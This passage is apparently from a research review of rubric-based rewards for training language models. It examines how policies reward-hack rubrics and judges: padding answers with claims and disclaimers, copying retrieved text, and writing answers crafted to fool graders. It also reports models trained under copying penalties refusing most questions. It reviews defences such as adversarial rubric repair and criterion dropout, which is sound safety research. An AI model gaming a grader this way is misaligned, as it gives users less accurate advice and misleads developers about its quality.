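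They also argue that the cheap judge is usually sufficient. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 judges on medical, legal and financial prompts, and had three frontier models grade the results. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Judges that agreed more with the frontier models did not reliably train better policies. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 37 on a HealthBench test, compared with 46 for the policy trained with Grok. Very poor judges did harm, and so did a Qwen3-8B model that graded a copy of itself during training, although it agreed with the frontier models reasonably well.

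This conflicts less with the Scale AI result than it appears to. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps and did not test specifically for reward hacking. At step 100 of the Scale AI runs, training with the weak and strong judges had produced HealthBench scores of 25.5 and 26.6, and the gap widened only later. Although steps are not directly comparable between the two set-ups, a cheap judge may be good enough for a short run but not for a long one. A cheap judge is also not necessarily weak. GPT-OSS-20B, the cheapest judge in Plesner and colleagues' price comparison at $0.08 per 1,000 answers, agreed with Scale AI's panel on over 90% of criteria, far more than GPT-4o-mini did.

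Another option is to combine two inexpensive judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B separately with five judges, using the same rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 25.7 before training to between 29.6 and 33.9, depending on the judge. Training with GPT-4o-mini gave the highest score, possibly because GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, although the ranking stayed similar when a model from another family regraded the answers. Several judges also rewarded length. On a subset of prompts where answers were limited to about 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B hit the limit, up from 4% before training.

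Averaging two judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone. Ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did help. These answers were given the group's average reward, so they had no effect on the GRPO update. Combined with a weighting that favored the more confident judge, this raised the HealthBench score to 36.4. The improvement on a science benchmark, from 40.6 to 41.2, was not statistically significant.

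The HealthBench gain may be somewhat inflated, because the team chose the cutoff for disagreement on a subset of HealthBench, and the results were sensitive to that cutoff. With another pair of judges, the score on that subset was 33.0 with a cutoff of 0.30, 30.1 with 0.25 and 27.3 with 0.35. The method also can't catch a mistake that both judges make. Many mistakes may be shared if partial credit and loose matching are as common across judges as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

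## When the rubric leaves out what makes an answer bad

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer a high score if the rubric has no criterion for what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run they had trained with the strong judge, because that judge mostly agreed with their panel of frontier models.

For each of 500 prompts, a panel of three models compared the policy's answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and they picked the same winner on only 27.8% of those.

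In the rubric-free comparison, the panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table's last column shows the changes found when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
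| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The paper gives two figures for the overall decline in this run. The 1.02 in the table is the average across the three panel models. The other figure, 0.95, appears in the paper's comparison of weak and strong judges and probably comes from GPT-5.4 alone, though the paper doesn't say so. In that comparison, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the decline from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against its untrained version.

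### Why longer answers earn more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Almost half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as the earlier example about plasma volume in pregnancy.

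A criterion of that kind checks whether one fact is right, but not whether the rest of the answer is. Suppose a rubric has nine presence-based criteria and one absence-based criterion that checks for errors, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer meets four of the nine and passes the error check, so it scores 0.5. A longer answer meets six of the nine but fails the error check because it contains false claims, so it scores 0.6. Training on this rubric would favor the longer answer.

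The policy changed as this explanation predicts. The share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, longer ones tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more absence-based ones.

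This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. They did not run the obvious test of training a policy on rubrics with a different balance. The judge also seems to affect answer length. With the same medical rubrics, answers grew 4.1-fold under the weak judge and 2.8-fold under the strong one, so the rubrics can't explain all of the growth.

The rubric-free judges are also language models, and their prompt included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That seems a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training produced. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that are wrong. One or two errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with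 10 claims would score 5 and one with 30 would score 3.

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher. The trained policy may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, but a patient reading its answers would still encounter more false statements.

The milder HealthBench result fits the proposed cause, since HealthBench rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. The result also makes HealthBench less reliable as an outside check on training. The policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points in this run, but rubric-free judges rated its answers to HealthBench prompts slightly worse overall than before. HealthBench rubrics are still 76.1% presence-based, so to some extent they reward coverage as the training rubrics do.

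### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

Sometimes the best response is to say that the available evidence can't answer the question. A rubric that lists what a response should contain can easily go wrong in these cases, because the rubric's writer has to notice the problem first. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks, each of which pairs a question with a small set of documents that can't support the requested conclusion. Each task also has a hidden certificate stating why the question can't be answered and which claims an honest answer may and may not make.

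One task is to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must be a single percentage to one decimal place, with no hedging, and must be completely faithful to the documents. The documents give no probability. They report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients.

A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric for this task. It gave 30 points for the form of the answer (one number, no hedging), 5 for using only the supplied documents, and 20 for stating 0.0% for prevention, on the reasoning that no trials exist. Another model then wrote an answer to exploit the rubric. That answer stated that the probability "is 0.0%" and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents don't allow an estimate, scored 36. The rubric is incomplete and, worse, its 0.0% criterion requires a false inference,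 since a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect.

The full experiment followed the same steps with eleven rubric writers. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an attacking answer to maximize the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the attacking answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacking answer against the certificate. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

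These rates measure how often a capable model can find, in one attempt, a dishonest answer that would earn at least as much reward as an honest one. They don't predict how often training would go wrong, because the attacker could read the rubric, which a policy usually can't, and the team didn't train a policy on any of the rubrics.

The team also tested rubrics written to match the certificates, on 45 hard tasks. None of the 45 was exploitable, compared with 36% for the best rubric writer on the same tasks. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the team had chosen tasks on which at least two of three rubric writers failed, and the matching rubrics had access to the same certificates that the checker used. The result mostly shows that a sound rubric is possible for someone who already knows why the question can't be answered.

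Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. Whether a rubric is exploitable also depends a good deal on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks got both exploitable and non-exploitable rubrics.

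The measured rate depends even more on the model that checks for violations. For one set of 45 rubrics, the team kept the attacking answers and the judge's scores fixed and changed only the checker. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged. Since Opus 5 was also the checker in the main experiment, the 8–26% range may be too low. But GPT-5.6-sol rejected three of the 45 honest answers, and the team found gaps in some certificates, so the strictest checker isn't necessarily the most accurate.

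### What a reference answer contributes

The certificates work much like a reference answer, since they give the rubric writer information that it might not work out alone. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) a reference answer from an existing dataset for each prompt. The model then wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The reference answers stood in for expert guidance, although some may have come from stronger language models rather than people.

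To measure how much the reference answers mattered, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so these results don't apply directly to rewards based on the weighted share of criteria met.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
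| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered performance by 3.9 points, about a third of the best rubrics' gain over a judge with no guidance. These rubrics did about as well as simply showing the judge the reference answer. They still beat unguided judging by 8.1 points, so rubrics can be useful even where nobody has a trusted answer. But the rubric writer then has to supply all the expertise, and its blind spots are likely to end up in the reward.

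Medicine has a large body of established knowledge that a model can draw on when it writes criteria. Lacking a reference answer could do more harm on an open research question, but this experiment doesn't test that. It also doesn't show whether reference answers help with faults the rubric omits, because HealthBench mostly rewards coverage.

Rubrics generated from reference responses may miss what makes an answer bad. The rubrics in the Scale AI experiment came from RubricHub, a collection generated this way, and 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that check whether something is present. A good reference response shows what to include, but not the many ways another answer could be padded, misleading or slightly false.

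### Using expert writing to test the rubric

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used trusted text in another way. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Judges then compared the replacement with the expert's original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

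Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. With a standard rubric written by GPT-5.6 for each paper, they scored the model's section higher every time. This supports the idea that rubrics can make a judge's errors worse. But if the expert sections were better, the judges were usually wrong without a rubric too, which counts against treating their rubric-free preferences as a measure of true quality.

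The team's explanation resembles the one from Scale AI. In a related test with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as writer and judge, the initial rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. An introduction that summarized the whole paper met many of these criteria, while the expert's version lost points for details the expert had left out on purpose. The sections were of similar length, so the advantage can't have come from length alone, and a checklist can also reward packing more details into the same space.

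To correct this, Li and colleagues changed the instructions a model follows to write rubrics. They gave an optimizer model examples where the rubrics ranked model-written text above the expert's, and it revised the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favor. On five held-out papers, the expert's average lead over the model-written text rose from −4.2 to as high as +2.76. The revised rubrics put less weight on coverage and more on selecting the right details for the section.

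A rubric tuned to separate human text from model text might reward superficial signs of human authorship. The optimizer had instructions to avoid such signs, but it may not have done so. Human evaluation is therefore important, but so far it has been small. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics and compared its writing blind with the original model's. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on story continuations.

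The paper's authors made all 38 judgments. The judgments show a large improvement over the starting model but don't compare the trained model with the experts. They also hardly support the claim "we've solved the AI slop problem", which Meta's Jason Weston made when announcing the work in September, as quoted in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). On Wikipedia articles, the method raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The authors suspect that the policy or the training judge was too weak for that task.

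### Attacking the rubric before training

Expert examples aren't available for every prompt. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for omissions by trying to exploit a rubric before any policy trains on it. In one of their examples, a question about the capital of France, the original rubric checks only the capital's name, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

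Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model writes directly from the prompt, without a reference answer. It then repeats the following steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
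3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge grades the same answer again. The revision stands only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. It keeps a record of earlier attacks so that new repairs don't undo old ones.

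Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better answer a higher score 70.11% of the time, with ties counting as half. After attack and repair, the rubrics did so 77.09% of the time. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines criteria without deliberately attacking them, reached 73.97%.

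Writing out the bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad and the quality judge didn't check them. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (on one benchmark, the average went from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria), so the gain came mostly from better criteria. Its size depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, one of the sources of the answer pairs, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which had started much higher.

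The team then trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 everyday user requests. Across five measures for each model, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. ChasingTail narrowly won the other two, which were raw win rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. RubricArmor led for that model too once the benchmarks corrected for length or style, with 33.64% against 31.89% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This suggests that its advantage doesn't come from longer answers, although some of the other margins are well under one point.

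These runs also show that the Scale AI result doesn't always generalize. Training on even the unrepaired rubrics raised the length-controlled win rate for all three models on AlpacaEval, where the judge doesn't see a rubric. So training on an incomplete rubric doesn't always make answers worse overall. The medical prompts, with their long lists of facts to include, may be an especially bad case.

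RubricArmor can repair only the defects that its attacker finds and its quality judge detects. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, three capable models disagreed widely about which answers broke the rules, even when they were given a certificate as a guide, and RubricArmor's quality judge has no certificate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired rubric. The method also needs many model calls for each prompt, though only once, before training starts.

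## Changing the criteria during training

RubricArmor repairs a rubric before training but then keeps it fixed, so a trick that satisfies one of the criteria keeps earning reward throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a team at Scale AI instead changed which criteria counted from one step to the next.

The team was mainly concerned about generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in the rubrics of many prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever else the answer contains. Training then reinforces the summary on every prompt that has the criterion.

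### Scores that rise and then fall

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the reward judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a much more expensive reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on questions and rubrics from outside the training set. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

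For the 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropout, medical scores from both judges rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the reference judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A constant bias in either judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, not make one curve fall while the other rises. Sonnet's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, for example if it scored a style too low and the policy adopted that style. But the answers do seem to have gotten worse. Late in the science run, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit.

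### How dropout works

Rubric Dropout changes only the reward calculation:

1. The judge grades every answer to a prompt against the full rubric, as usual.
2. The program randomly drops a share *f* of the criteria, keeping at least three.
3. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
4. At the next training step, the program makes a new random selection.

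Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call.

If a training program scores answers on a subset of the rubric's criteria, it must use the same subset for every answer to a prompt, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets the first four and answer B meets only the first two. If the program scores A on criteria 4, 5 and 6 but B on criteria 1, 2 and 6, A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. With a shared subset, A can't score below B, because it meets every criterion that B meets.

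The random selection makes the reward noisier, and the team's argument for the method rests on which answers get the most noise. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be answer $i$'s verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. On the full rubric, the answer's lead over its group is $u_i = \sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead has

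$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, which makes no difference once GRPO has rescaled the scores. The variance is largest when one answer's lead over another depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

For example, suppose an answer leads its group by 4 points because it meets a criterion of weight 8 that half the group meets. An answer to another prompt also leads by 4 points, but through four such criteria of weight 2. With *f* at 0.5, both leads average 2 points. The first is 4 points half the time and zero otherwise, so its variance is 4. The second has a variance of 1 and is zero only about once in 16 selections. Training should therefore progress more slowly toward tricks that satisfy a single criterion than toward broadly better answers.

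However, the formula affects real achievements as well as tricks. If only one answer gets a crucial fact right, its lead may also come from a single criterion, and its reward becomes just as noisy. A wrongly credited criterion also keeps its average influence relative to the others. There is therefore reason to expect the formula to slow reward hacking, but not to end it. The team treats the argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

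Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. One medical rubric, for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an injury in young children, has two criteria that both require the answer to say the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time.

A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria before training, then drops each whole group half the time. The grouping is imperfect. Two criteria in the same rubric that require the peak age of 2 to 3 years ended up in different groups.

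### A slower decline

The table shows the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, when the runs without dropout were already past their peaks.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
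| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At the largest size, dropping half the criteria raised the late score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The team tried other rates on the medical prompts and recommends dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. Dropping 60% made the policy score 0.5 points lower than it did without dropout, possibly because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

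Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. At step 600, the training judge still credited 34.7% of the science criteria against the reference judge's verdict, down from 43.4%. The advantage lasted when the team extended the runs to two passes through the training data.

With 50% dropout, the peak score hardly changed in medicine (from 31.2% to 31.5%) and rose only modestly in science (from 67.5% to 69.8%). Stopping near the peak would have helped far more than dropout did. In science, the peak without dropout was ten points above the late average with dropout. Picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates that peak somewhat, but dropout still looks most useful for developers who can't tell when to stop training.

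The medical gains are also hard to separate from chance. The team ran each set-up only once, except for 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which they ran twice. The first run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the second scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between these runs is larger than any medical gain in the table. The science evidence is stronger, with gains in all six comparisons, the largest at 8 billion parameters.

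The same caution applies to Block Dropout. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of domain and model size. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical set-up and is based on only the second run of each method. In the first pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Dropout can't help with a fault that no criterion covers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps during training. In their example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

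In their method, OpenAI's o3-mini compares pairs of answers at each step, one from the current policy and one from either the untrained policy or the previous step's policy. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these criteria to the human-written rubric.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval to 55.0%, from 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone. Much of that gain may reflect longer answers, because the length-controlled win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Adding the same general criteria to every prompt, much as Meta did in RIFL, gave a length-controlled win rate of 30.3%. The new method led these fixed criteria more clearly on Arena-Hard, by 56.5% to 53.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, it scored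 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for the human-written rubrics alone.

These results show somewhat better policies, but Rezaei and colleagues did not track a reference judge's score against the training judge's, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write initial criteria for most prompts. During training, it reads a group of the policy's answers and the material the policy found, then adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria penalize faults in the answers, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

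The method keeps the rubric short by deleting added criteria on which all the answers score the same, then keeping only those whose scores vary most. Removing the evolving criteria lowered average benchmark performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The comparison did not measure how often the policy copied.

Shao and colleagues also found that the method didn't depend on an expensive judge. The policy scored 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 59.6 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, did both. Plesner and colleagues, by contrast, saw harm when a Qwen3-8B model graded a copy of itself. Shao and colleagues may have avoided this because their criteria were based on search results, which gave the weak judge specific facts to look for.

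Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Comparing answers also won't reveal a fault that all of them share.

### Leaving less to the judge

Some criteria don't require a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe RLR³, a method they used at Huawei to train a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The same language model judges the remaining criteria directly.

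RLR³ also withholds the correct value from the language model during extraction, because the model might copy it instead of reading the answer. It never gives the model the image either, because the model might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that doesn't state it.

The team tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit to three of the four kinds of bad answer. The fourth kind, irrelevant answers, rarely got undeserved credit from any version.

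| Grading set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the program check slightly improved accuracy on ordinary answers but made the grader easier to fool. A developer who tested only on ordinary answers would have chosen the version that was easier to fool. The differences are modest, though, and RLR³ still gave undeserved credit in 18% of cases where an answer was written to fool it.

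On average across 15 benchmarks, policies trained with RLR³ scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for the final answer. Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy with an ordinary rubric reward, so the gain could come from using any rubric rather than from the safer grading.

Perfect grading also doesn't fix a badly weighted reward. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to cite the minimal set of features needed for an answer, and a program graded it without error. The first version of the reward put more weight on including relevant features than on leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the average number of unnecessary features rose from 0.5 to 2.0, and the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected the same imbalance in their medical rubrics, but here grading errors can't be the cause.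 The researchers then changed the reward so that adding unnecessary features always scored worse than giving the minimal answer.

### Fixes that backfired

The POW3R method gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. This makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. But when a policy has just discovered how to exploit a criterion, only some of its answers do so. The judge's verdicts on that criterion then vary a lot, so POW3R gives it extra weight.

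In the medical test in *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R's late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and it scored lower at every checkpoint the team compared. The training judge also wrongly credited more criteria under POW3R, 42.2% against 40.4%. This was a single run of a modified version. The rubrics lacked the category labels that POW3R uses to balance its weights, and the team left out its smoothing over time. The repeated dropout runs differed enough that a gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence that POW3R does harm.

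*DR Tulu* also uses variation in scores to decide which criteria to keep, and its evolving rubrics helped. A criterion's scores can vary widely because it separates good answers from bad ones, or because only some answers fool the judge. DR Tulu can also add a negative criterion when a trick appears, whereas POW3R only reweights existing criteria.

Penalties can backfire more severely. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward came from simple measures of wording, without a rubric or judge. Across six matched sets of runs, the rate of verbatim copying was 0.99 with a format penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only a separate cleaning step. Nagori's controlled comparison attributes the increase to the penalty, although 0.27 is not the rate for training with neither the penalty nor the cleaning step.

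The copying also made the answers less accurate. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy when Nagori counted only answers the policies stated themselves. The original models averaged 0.51. A judge that checks only whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text would still rate the copied passages as highly faithful.

Penalizing copying directly can make a model refuse questions instead. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages, again without a rubric. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. A KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from its starting point, kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and emptier.
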